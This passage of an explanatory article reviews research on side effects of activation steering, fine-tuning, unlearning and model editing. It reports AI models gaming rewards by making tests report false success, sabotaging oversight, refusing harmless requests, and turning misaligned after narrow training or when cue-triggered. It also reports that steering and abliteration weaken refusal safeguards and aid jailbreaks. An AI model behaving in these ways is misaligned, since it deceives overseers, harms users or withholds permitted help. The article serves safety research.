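The model reads each behaviour in the same way as the features in the earlier example of superposition. If h = (1, 3), firmness reads 1 and warmth reads −0.6 + 2.4 = 1.8. The company now adds 2v, which gives h′ = (3, 3). Firmness rises to 3, as intended, and warmth falls to −1.8 + 2.4 = 0.6. In general,

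change in the reading of w = α(v · w)

which here is 2 × (−0.6) = −1.2.

How much a pupil notices depends on how the model uses the warmth reading. If the tutor writes a friendly opening only when warmth exceeds 1, this message loses it. A message that started at 3 would keep its friendly opening, because its warmth would fall only to 1.8. A test on a few very friendly conversations could therefore miss the side effect.

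The formula gives the same change in both directions, so adding 2w would lower firmness by 1.2. The effects on the output can still be very unequal. Suppose each unit of warmth adds 2 points to the score for a friendly opening, while each unit of firmness adds only 0.2 points to the score for "No". Steering towards firmness then lowers the score for the friendly opening by 2.4 points, while steering towards warmth lowers the score for "No" by only 0.24.

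### Later layers and large doses

Steering can also change a behaviour whose direction is perpendicular to v. Suppose a neuron in a later layer outputs 0 until firmness exceeds 2, then outputs the excess. Each unit of its output adds 4 units of "lecturing" to the running list. Before steering, firmness is 1 and the neuron outputs 0. Steering raises firmness to 3, so the neuron outputs 1 and lecturing rises by 4. Nobody could have predicted this from the angle between the two directions at the layer where the company intervened.

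Each token the model generates also depends on the ones before it, so a changed opening affects the rest of the response. A model that has begun with "Sure" instead of "Sorry", for example, tends to go on to comply. Xiong and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of steered and unsteered models on the same responses. The difference was largest over the first few tokens and then quickly levelled off.

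The size of the addition also matters, because large additions push the activations into a range that the later layers rarely or never received in training. Gupta and Gupta found that activations had an average length of 26.7 in Llama-3.2-3B and 103.7 in a Qwen model. An addition of length 20 is therefore 19 per cent of the average length in Qwen and 75 per cent in Llama, and an addition of length 50 is 48 per cent in Qwen and 187 per cent in Llama. Additions of a size that worked for Qwen severely damaged Llama's text.

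Steering can make a result harder to interpret even when the text stays readable. When Gupta and Gupta subtracted their direction from a model trained to follow the prompt, the share of answers that clearly followed neither the prompt nor memory was 0.41, against 0.27 in the comparison. They compared each result with random directions of equal length to separate the effect of their direction from that of any change of the same size. In Llama, the effect also depended on the layer. Subtracting the direction at layer 15 lowered the rate of following the prompt by 0.196 more than a random direction did, but at layer 21 by only 0.018 more.

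### Spillover between kinds of refusal

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, measured spillover in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their main experiment covered five reasons for refusing a request: harm, copyright, sexual content, deception and other breaches of policy. They represented each category by a subspace, here a plane spanned by two directions, because a single direction captured too little. They then removed the part of the activations that lay in one category's plane and measured the change in

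margin = log P(REFUSE) − log P(COMPLY)

on requests from every category. This is a form of ablation, and usually a stronger intervention than adding a direction.

Removing a category's plane affected other categories nearly as much as the category itself. In Llama-3-8B, the margin changed by an average of 4.06 for the category's own requests and 3.71 for the others, changing the odds of refusing by factors of about 58 and 41. The margin changes were 5.03 and 4.73 for Gemma-2-9B, and 3.11 and 2.99 for Mistral-7B. Removing random planes had effects 147 to 319 times smaller, but this is a weak baseline because a random plane in a space of thousands of dimensions contains almost none of the activations.

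Some effects ran mainly one way. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the plane for deception greatly changed refusals of sexual and harmful requests, while removing either of those planes did little to refusals of deceptive ones. Overlap cannot explain this, because it is the same in both directions:

overlap = average of the squared cosines of the angles between the two planes

For two single directions with a cosine of −0.6, such as the tutor's firmness and warmth, the overlap would be 0.36. Squaring the cosine removes its sign, so the overlap cannot show whether a behaviour will rise or fall. Sharma and colleagues link the asymmetry to a second angle, between a category's plane and the directions that best track the choice between refusing and complying. Strong effects occurred mainly when two categories overlapped and the one the researchers removed lay close to those directions.

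Overlap alone predicted the size of an effect poorly. Its correlation with the effects was about 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B (12 per cent of the variation) and 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B. The pattern was different in Mistral-Small-24B.

These results probably overstate how far steering one behaviour disturbs an unrelated one. All five categories are kinds of refusal, and in each the model either refuses or complies. Sharma and colleagues took this shared refuse-or-comply signal out of the planes before measuring overlap, but left it in the planes they removed from the model, so much of the spillover could come from losing that one signal. A replication on sycophancy showed broadly similar patterns, though the effects varied in strength between model families.

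### Harmless aims and weaker safeguards

Xiong and colleagues built one steering direction to make models answer harmless requests more readily and another to make them produce valid JSON, using only harmless data for both. They then sent the steered models 400 harmful requests and counted how often the models complied.

Both directions had the intended effect. In Llama-3-8B, the first reduced refusals of harmless requests from 2 per cent to none, and the second raised the share of valid JSON outputs from 63 to 69 per cent. But the first also raised compliance with harmful requests from 2 to 38.5 per cent. In Llama-2-7B, steering towards JSON, a data format unrelated to safety, raised compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 11.5 per cent.

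Steering also helped attackers who automatically rewrite a request until the model complies. One such attack succeeded against Llama-2-7B 77 per cent of the time without steering, 88.75 per cent with the JSON direction and 95 per cent with the other direction. Two other attacks, tried on only 50 requests each, also succeeded more often with steering. The smallest of those increases, from 10 to 14 per cent, was a difference of two requests.

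Xiong and colleagues explain the result with the same arithmetic as in the tutor example. Suppose a model refuses when its reading of "harmful" passes some threshold. Adding αv shifts that reading by α(w · v), where w is the direction for harm, so a negative shift can move a harmful request below the threshold. In a two-dimensional map of the activations at layer 30, about 60 per cent of harmful requests crossed to the harmless side under either steering direction. Such maps distort distances, so the figure is only suggestive. The shift in the first few tokens is better evidence for a related explanation, that steering makes the model less likely to begin its response with a refusal.

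The three models in the study date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. According to the summary of a later version of *Steering Externalities*, directions for truthfulness and reasoning also weakened safeguards. In a preliminary trial, Xiong and colleagues reduced the damage by including harmful requests in the data they used to derive the direction. They recommend repeating safety tests whenever the direction, layer or strength changes.

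### Steering against bias

The side effects of steering can outweigh an improvement in the target behaviour. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examines errors that models make because a prompt hints at a wrong answer. Steering at a strength chosen for each model corrected 7 to 20 per cent of those errors and preserved at least 90 per cent of the correct answers.

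The value of this trade-off depends on how common the errors are. Suppose a tutor answers 800 questions correctly and makes 100 errors because of hints. Steering would correct at most 20 of the errors, but it could also lose 80 of the correct answers, even if it preserved 90 per cent of them. The tutor would be less sycophantic but wrong more often. Steering with the direction for one bias also partly reduced other biases, though never as well as their own directions did.

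A single summary score can hide the changes that steering causes in other behaviours. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares the effects of steering meant to reduce social stereotypes in pretrained models, which have learned only to continue text, and in fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotypes.

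In an invented example, a model gives 50 stereotyped answers, 30 that contradict the stereotype and 20 that do neither. After steering, the counts are 49, 46 and 5. A researcher who counts only the first two kinds would find that the stereotyped share fell from 62.5 to 51.6 per cent and conclude that the steering had worked, although the number of stereotyped answers fell by only one.

The paper hypothesises that the cause is fine-tuning, which makes activations vary more unevenly across directions and so entangles unrelated behaviours. If so, a direction tested on a pretrained model may be less precise in the fine-tuned model that users receive.

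### Concise and less expert

Instructions also affect behaviours they don't target. The best-known example of a stylistic side effect comes from *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 12 style words, such as "friendly" and "concise", from a survey of 127 papers on conversational agents. They asked three models to answer 200 conversation openings in each style and without any style, producing 12,200 messages. Another model, Qwen3-8B, judged which of two answers showed more of a given trait. A score of 50 per cent means no difference from the unstyled answer.

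Answers from models told to be concise won only 25.6 per cent of comparisons on expertise and 23.2 per cent on helpfulness. Using the word "efficient" also shortened answers, but they won more often, at 37.8 per cent on expertise and 33.8 per cent on helpfulness. Part of the effect may come from the judge treating length as a sign of expertise. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) also reports severe side effects in every model tested when prompts asked for changes such as a different reading level or level of formality. More detailed prompts barely helped.

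Cho and colleagues then selected five pairs with strong side effects and tried to restore the lost trait in each, either by asking for both traits or by steering towards the lost one. Each cell gives the score for the requested style, then the score for the trait it had suppressed.

| Requested style / suppressed trait | Style instruction alone | Instruction for both | Style instruction plus steering |
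|---|---|---|---|
| Concise / expert | 81.2% / 28.1% | 48.2% / 70.9% | 36.7% / 66.0% |
| Efficient / helpful | 53.2% / 29.1% | 39.4% / 94.5% | 31.5% / 94.1% |
| Curious / empathetic | 82.2% / 43.8% | 93.4% / 87.8% | 94.0% / 82.0% |
| Engaging / impartial | 98.2% / 30.4% | 99.0% / 48.4% | 94.8% / 47.4% |
| Polite / efficient | 69.7% / 44.0% | 98.3% / 64.1% | 95.9% / 45.9% |

Steering restored expertise but reduced conciseness. Asking for both did little better, and gave almost the same scores as asking for expertise alone (47.9 and 70.9 per cent). Empathy, by contrast, returned without any loss of curiosity, so only some traits compete with each other. In all five pairs, steering did no better than the simpler instruction on the suppressed trait.

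### Removing refusal

"Abliteration" permanently edits a model's weights, targeting the direction associated with refusal. Its users expect the edited model to behave like the original, except that it no longer refuses requests. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested this expectation on a task with nothing to refuse.

Fafuła asked the original and edited versions of two models, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B, to play a research director predicting whether a share on the Warsaw stock exchange would rise or fall. Each version received the same briefings about 60 companies over 18 weeks and answered five times per case, making 5,400 predictions per version and 21,600 in all. The original models never refused, so a difference could not come from the edited versions answering questions the originals had declined. Weekly share prices are so hard to predict that a consistent difference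 would reflect a change in inclination rather than skill.

| Edited model compared with original | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the argument against its own prediction | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Predictions limited to one week | −0.24 points | −42.0 points |

The increase in optimism is the best-supported result. Fafuła registered this hypothesis before collecting the data, and the increase appeared both in weeks when the market rose and in weeks when it fell. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the increase were 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 points for Qwen.

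Stated confidence moved in opposite directions in the two models, so measuring the side effect in one would have given the wrong prediction for the other, although Gemma's average barely moved. The share of Gemma's predictions with a confidence of 0.60 or less grew from 16 to 30 per cent, but Fafuła chose that cut-off after seeing the data. Both edited models used fewer words of doubt when arguing against their own predictions, but their repeated answers to the same case agreed about as often as before, so a user who judged caution by the wording would have noticed a change that was absent from the decisions.

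The study is a draft by one independent researcher and covers one task in Polish. Both edited models came from the same supplier, whose exact procedure is not public, so some of the differences could come from something other than the removal of refusal. Fafuła had to discard and repeat one run, for example, because the edited Gemma came with an outdated prompt-formatting file that garbled its instructions. An earlier pilot had suggested that the edit reduced doubt, but the two versions had been compressed by different methods, and the clean comparison overturned that finding.

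### Making directions perpendicular

Removing the overlap between two directions prevents one side effect but can cause others. In the tutor example, subtracting the part of v that lies along w and restoring the length to 1 gives (0.8, 0.6). Adding this direction leaves warmth unchanged, because (0.8 × −0.6) + (0.6 × 0.8) = 0. But each unit now raises firmness by only 0.8, so a gain of 2 requires a dose of 2.5. That dose moves the activations from (1, 3) to (3, 4.5), which will change any other behaviour that depends on the second entry. The original direction left that entry at 3.

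Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested whether steering one personality trait changes the others less when the traits' directions are perpendicular. They steered Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B towards and away from each of five traits, had GPT-4o-mini rate the answers from 1 to 5, and measured the difference in ratings. With the original directions in Llama, steering openness changed openness by 3.1 points and neuroticism by 3.5 in the opposite direction. After they made all five directions perpendicular, openness changed by 2.9 points and neuroticism by 3.0.

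Averaged over the five traits, the largest side effect fell only from 3.1 to 2.9 points in Llama and from 2.6 to 2.2 in Ministral. The judge may account for some of the remaining effect, since a lively, curious answer can also seem less anxious. Later layers could produce the rest, as in the example of the neuron that triggers lecturing.

Fluency fell compared with scores from the group's earlier work, from 5.0 to about 4.4 for answers steered towards openness and from 3.8 to about 2.8 for answers steered away from it. The intended effects kept most of their strength, whereas *Activation-Space Personality Steering* found that strict orthogonality weakened such effects substantially.

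*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports more success with a sequential method, which trains each new direction to account for the shifts caused by earlier ones. The paper claims precise control of all five traits at once, but leaves tests on models of 70 billion parameters or more to future work. Perpendicular directions alone would not establish such control, because Bhandari and colleagues used them and still found interference.

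### Choosing the least damaging push

A developer can instead keep the intended push and look for the least harmful way to achieve it. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define damage as

damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where h is the original list of activations, x is the steered one, and Σ records how strongly ordinary text activates each direction and which entries vary together. If the first entry has an average square of 9, the second has 1 and the two are unrelated, a shift of 1 costs 9 along the first and 1 along the second. Their method, COAST, fixes how closely x must align with the steering direction, keeps its length unchanged, and searches for the x with the least damage.

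In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the fall in accuracy on six short tests closely tracked this measure. Simply adding a direction to Gemma-2-9B changed the target behaviour in 30 to 40 per cent of cases but reduced performance by 10 to 20 per cent. COAST was up to 20 per cent more accurate than simple addition when both were equally successful at changing the target behaviour.

Most of that gain seems to come from preserving the activations' length. Slerp, a simpler method, rotates the activations towards the direction without changing their length, but ignores Σ. Averaged over all strengths, COAST's accuracy was within 0.4 points of Slerp's in each of the four models, and its success rate ranged from 0.7 points lower to 2.1 points higher.

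COAST adds little overhead. It needs a sample of ordinary activations to estimate Σ, and it generated text 0.9 to 4.0 per cent more slowly than the unsteered model. Its larger limitation is that Σ penalises changes heavily in frequently used directions but lightly in rarely used ones, so a large push in a rare direction can take the model far outside its normal range with little penalty. The tests also measured accuracy, so they could miss a tutor becoming cold while its answers stayed accurate. A developer who cares about warmth could give its direction extra weight in Σ, but would first have to know that warmth was at risk.

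### Steering only when needed

Side effects matter less if the model is steered less often. Conditional steering, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds the direction only when the activations meet some condition. The company could steer its tutor only when a message seems to contain a wrong answer, and not when a pupil asks for help with an essay.

The result depends on how accurately the check can detect the condition from the model's activations. Suppose 500 of 10,000 messages contain a wrong answer, and the check detects 90 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. The company would steer 450 messages that need it, miss 50, and steer 475 that don't. Without the check, it would steer all 9,500 messages that don't need it, so the check is a large improvement. But in more than half of the messages it steered, steering would still cause side effects for no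 benefit.

The check must also read activations that the steering has not yet altered, or the steering will affect the check that triggers it. On the 450 messages with a real mistake, the tutor is still as cold as it would be under constant steering, and a cold reply may matter most to pupils who have just got something wrong.

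## How training, unlearning and editing change behaviours they did not target

The side effects of steering end when the developer stops adding the direction, but a change to the weights persists and can affect any later conversation. If the company fine-tunes its tutor on conversations about wrong sums, the tutor may also respond differently to essays.

### How one training step spreads

Each layer applies the same weights to every text. Suppose a matrix of weights receives the activations a on a training example, and its output should move in the direction u to reduce the model's error. A training step then changes the weights so that, for any input x,

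change in output = η(a · x)u

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Let a be (1, 0) for a question about multiplication and x be (0.6, 0.8) for one about a historical date. The output on the date question then moves in the same direction as the output on the multiplication question, and 0.6 times as far. It would stay the same only if the two lists were perpendicular. Steering adds the same amount to every input, whereas a training step adds more to inputs that resemble the example. A full training run takes many steps in many layers, so this formula cannot give its total effect.

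Spillover also depends on which behaviours the training examples fail to rule out. Training adjusts the weights until the examples' answers become likely, and more than one disposition can produce those answers. The company wants a tutor that checks the sum, but if the pupil is wrong in every conversation it uses, a tutor that simply contradicts the pupil would fit the examples equally well.

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an AI agent that repairs safety failures by generating examples and fine-tuning models on them. For sycophancy, the agent included conversations in which the user correctly points out a mistake, so a model that always contradicted the user would not fit the training data. Qwen-2.5-7B's score on a separate sycophancy test fell from 68 to 42 per cent (lower is better), while its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam, barely changed, from 52.9 to 52.4 per cent.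 But when the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with settings they had chosen for Qwen, its accuracy on the exam fell from 46 to 12 per cent. The agent avoided this drop by devoting 85 per cent of Llama's training to ordinary data, but it reduced sycophancy less.

### Narrow training and broad misconduct

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not mention the flaws. The resulting model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Models trained on secure code did not develop it, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause.

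*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after training on bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. One model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Training on correct advice in the same fields did not cause the effect. The effect also appeared when the researchers rewarded a reasoning model for inaccurate answers without giving it any to copy. A reward carries much less information than a written example, which suggests that training drew on something the model already contained.

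Emergent misalignment also occurs in newer and larger models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell after insecure-code training in all four models tested, including a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters. The damage varies between questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict how badly a model would do on different questions from its activations on those questions before the narrow training. They also varied the training schedule, but found no strong case of a model fitting the narrow examples equally well and staying better aligned.

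Training on harmless data can have unexpected effects too. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model trained on outdated bird names began to behave as if it were in the 19th century, even in conversations that had nothing to do with birds.

Most of these datasets contain only bad examples, which is unlikely in practice. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers, mild misalignment appeared once 75 per cent of the code was insecure or 25 per cent of the health advice was wrong. A few bad examples in a large dataset are therefore unlikely to produce such blatant effects on ordinary test questions.

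### A persona that fits the examples

The leading explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, or personas, from its original training text. Insecure code is more likely to come from a careless or malicious speaker than from a conscientious one. Training on the 6,000 insecure answers makes such a speaker more prominent, which raises the probability of all those answers and of everything else that speaker would say. A narrow rule, "write insecure code but otherwise behave well", would also fit the examples, but work by Soligo and colleagues (2026) suggests that the broad solution is easier to learn.

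Wang and colleagues looked for such personas with a sparse autoencoder that split GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after training on bad answers, steered with each, and kept ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

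Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated this approach in four models with public weights. Steering with single features raised misalignment rates in aligned models to as much as 62 per cent and returned misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

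Control in both directions is better evidence than the features' labels, since an autoencoder can produce features that look meaningful by chance. But a single persona does not fully explain the misbehaviour. Models trained on different kinds of bad answers misbehaved in different ways, and no model's pattern matched the effect of any one feature. For example, steering with the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors.

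### Repairs that leave something behind

Emergent misalignment is easy to reduce. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on good examples. This took 35 steps, with four examples per step. Fine-tuning on secure code reduced the model's misalignment score to 0.1 per cent, and fine-tuning on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent. However, the model fine-tuned on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one fine-tuned on secure code. The health advice had mainly suppressed the broad misalignment without removing the tendency to write insecure code that caused it.

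Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether such repairs still work when a question contains a cue from the bad training data. In one experiment, they trained a model on recipes that contained poison only if they included fish. In others, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, or a statement that the request was for a class.

| Training | Model | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
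|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | GPT-4o | 0% ("bored on a road trip") | 8.7% ("bored on a fishing trip") |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, which users request for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |

Dubiński and colleagues explain this by splitting what a model learns into a general tendency and one tied to certain contexts. Good data from other contexts weakens the general tendency but can leave the other in place. Even with the cue, repairing the model with ordinary chat after the bad training left about 4 misaligned answers in 1,000, whereas mixing the two kinds of data left more than 200.

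### When a model learns to cheat

The bad examples in these experiments were deliberate. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect from reward hacking, a flaw that can arise in ordinary training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for instance by making tests report success when the code does not work.

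MacDiarmid and colleagues let models learn such cheats in a realistic training set-up, and the models became misaligned in other ways too. According to Dubiński and colleagues, ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts then reduced misalignment on chat-like tests to zero. But up to 70 per cent of the earlier misalignment remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools. For example, a model that had misbehaved in 20 per cent of such tasks might still have done so in 14 per cent. The safety training improved behaviour mainly in the kind of situation it covered.

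Wang and colleagues found a milder version of the effect. A model that learned to cheat on real programming problems showed no misalignment on their main test, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

### Supplying the trait during training

A developer can sometimes prevent spillover by supplying an explanation for the bad behaviour during training. Inoculation prompting does this with an instruction, such as telling the model that cheating is allowed on this task. An obedient assistant would then cheat, so examples of cheating no longer favour a malicious persona. The developer removes the instruction before deployment. In Anthropic's study, this reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, and the company has begun using the technique to train Claude.

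The instruction used for inoculation can itself come to trigger the unwanted behaviour, as can similar instructions. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The trained model behaved well without an instruction, but gave misaligned answers when told that it was a "maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompt had no such effect on the original model. They also trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a question used the training data's format. With inoculation, seven of ten models did so at most 1 per cent of the time, but restoring the training instruction raised the rate to nearly 100 per cent.

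These models learned from answers that other systems or people had written, whereas in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, the instruction used in training triggered misalignment in 11.6 per cent of its answers if it had written the training data itself, and in 21.6 per cent if another model had. Including written reasoning in the data also reduced this effect. Anthropic's models learned from their own attempts, which included written reasoning, so they may be less sensitive to such cues. But the 75 to 90 per cent figure does not measure this risk, because it comes from tests without the training instruction.

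Preventive steering supplies the trait through the activations. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, added the direction for an unwanted trait while fine-tuning a model on data that would otherwise teach it. In simplified form,

shift that the examples call for = shift from steering + shift that the weights learn

Suppose fitting the training examples requires 3 units of sycophancy. If steering supplies all 3 during training, the weights learn none, and the model is no more sycophantic than before once the developer stops steering. If steering supplies only 2, the weights learn the remaining one.

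Runjin Chen's group compared preventive steering with steering against the trait after training. Steering after training reduced the trait but also lowered accuracy on the MMLU exam questions. Preventive steering limited the trait and preserved MMLU accuracy better, but the developer has to know which trait the data will teach. Dubiński and colleagues report that Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared defences, including preventive steering, and found that mixing in carefully selected ordinary examples was the most effective. Mixing in ordinary data can also hide misalignment, so this method needs testing with cues that might reveal it.

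### Unlearning and neighbouring knowledge

The simplest form of unlearning reverses ordinary training, so each step makes the model less likely to continue an unwanted text correctly. The formula for a training step implies that the same change also affects the model's predictions on any other text that produces overlapping activations. Unlearning how to make a virus more dangerous may therefore also remove some of the model's knowledge of basic virology.

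Developers usually add a second goal to limit the damage:

loss = forget term + λ × retain term

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced one such method, RMU, in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Its forget term pushes the activations on hazardous texts towards a fixed random direction, so later layers can no longer extract the information. Its retain term, weighted by λ, penalises any change in the activations on ordinary texts. This protects only what those texts cover, so if they include little virology, the model can lose its knowledge of virology with almost no penalty.

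In Li and colleagues' results, for example, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on questions about hazardous biology fell from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Its MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 per cent, but it lost much of its introductory knowledge of virology and computer security. A broad average can hide such a loss. If MMLU's 57 subjects counted equally, losing 30 points in each of two subjects would lower the average by only about 1 point.

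Damage to related knowledge does not prove that a model has forgotten what it was meant to forget. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch et al., 2024) examined a model whose developers had tried to make it forget Harry Potter. The model had lost knowledge of related subjects but answered Harry Potter questions about as well as the original model.

Better methods can reduce the damage, but some of it follows from the goal of removing hazardous knowledge, because hazardous answers often depend on ordinary facts that students and doctors also need. The developer has to decide which of these facts the model may lose before anyone can say which losses are side effects.

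### Editing a single fact

Model editing aims at a smaller target. One well-known method, ROME, treats an MLP as a lookup table. A list of activations k that represents the subject goes in, and a list v that represents facts about it comes out. The editor changes the weights so that k produces a new list, v*. For another subject with activations x, the output also changes:

change in output = (v* − v) × (c · x)/(c · k)

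Here c is a version of k that gives less weight to directions common in ordinary text. If the ratio for another subject is 0.6, the output for that subject moves by 60 per cent of the intended change. *AlphaEdit* (Fang et al., 2024) restricts the edit to directions perpendicular to a sample of knowledge that should stay the same, which makes the ratio zero for that sample. As with the retain term in unlearning, the protection is weaker for anything the sample leaves out.

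An edit can also change too little. If the company corrects the tutor's answer to 17 × 6, its answers to 6 × 17 and 102 ÷ 6 should change too. Cohen and colleagues (2023) call these consequences ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They found that editing methods often failed to produce them. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. A test that only repeats the edited question would miss this failure, as well as any damage to other facts.

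*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found almost no relation between the layers where a fact seems to be stored and the layers where editing it works best. The paper located facts with causal tracing, which garbles the subject's name in a prompt, restores the original activations at one layer at a time, and records where this brings back the right answer. The choice of layer to edit predicted success much better than the tracing results did. This may be because each layer adds information to a shared representation, so an edit at one layer can override what another supplied.

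A later paper, *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024), compared ways of choosing which components to change. Some methods choose components by their effect on the output. Guo, Syed and colleagues instead chose the components that look up the fact, rather than those that pass it on. These edits had fewer side effects and held up better when the question took a different form. Hase and colleagues' result is therefore evidence against using causal tracing to guide editing, but not against every explanation of how a model recalls facts.

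### Automated researchers and ten failures

The best evidence that training can fix a behaviour without much damage elsewhere comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents to search for training methods to mitigate ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, reward hacking and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past safeguards). For each failure, they chose a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters that had plenty of room to improve.

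Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, wrote out a method, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could see one another's scores before they tried again. They could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and a monitor checked their code before each run.

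Each failure had three to five tests. For each test, the score was

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so a method had to improve on every test to score above zero. An ordinary average would give shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 a score of 0.6. Researchers also measured exam knowledge with MMLU, school maths with GSM8K and instruction-following with IFEval. They rejected a method if the 95 per cent confidence interval for any of these scores lay entirely below the original model's.

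The best method for each failure closed between 26 per cent of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96 per cent, for reward hacking. These methods also improved results on a test that the agents never saw. The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Another AI model also held conversations of up to five turns designed to provoke the failure and rated the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The trained models did better than the originals for almost every failure and conversation length.

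The size of the improvement depended on how the researchers measured it. On prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in a document, the method closed 79 per cent of the gap on the tests, and the rating in three-turn conversations fell from 8.7 to 2.1. On deception, it closed 82 per cent of the gap, but the rating fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, and the model still behaved badly in many of the conversations.

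Using several tests was important. When agents worked on a single prompt-injection test, their best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that test and 69.4 per cent on one unseen test. But it closed only 2 per cent of the gap on a second unseen test, and widened the gap by 11.9 per cent on a third. A developer who had checked only the first unseen test would have thought the fix was general.

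Many methods included safeguards against spillover. About 63 per cent replayed ordinary data or penalised departures from the original model's predictions. About 55 per cent used matched pairs of examples, such as the same question with and without user pressure. These pairs make it harder for a broader disposition to fit the data. The study did not compare side effects with and without these safeguards, so it doesn't show how much each one helped.

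### Comparison with human researchers

Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods covering seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours for each method. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap over several runs, compared with 20 per cent for the average human idea.

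The setup favoured the agents, which could test about 150 methods per failure and improve them in response to the scores, while the people submitted ideas without seeing any results. Picking the highest of about 150 noisy scores also overstates how well the best method works. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and treat the result as evidence that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

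### What the ability tests let through

The detailed results are less favourable than Anthropic's summary, which describes the fixes as improving the target behaviours without degrading capabilities. Exam knowledge held steady or improved for eight of the ten methods, but school maths fell by 10 points after the training against reward hacking and by 5 after the training against social bias. Instruction-following fell for all ten methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

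Each of these methods passed because the tests were small. A score usually had to fall by more than about 11 to 13 points before the researchers could be confident it was lower. Chen and colleagues therefore say the check rules out a collapse but does not establish that ability is unchanged. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases. If rises and falls were equally likely and independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,024. The ten cases share only five original models, so the true odds are less extreme, but a real loss of instruction-following is the more likely explanation.

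### Over-refusal

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. For example, "How do I kill a process on my computer?" shares words, and probably activations, with a request for help with violence. If the training examples contain only harmful requests and refusals, a model can fit them by refusing anything similar, or everything. Zhang, Sleight and Benton's agent therefore generated a harmless counterpart for each set of harmful requests and measured wrongful refusals separately.

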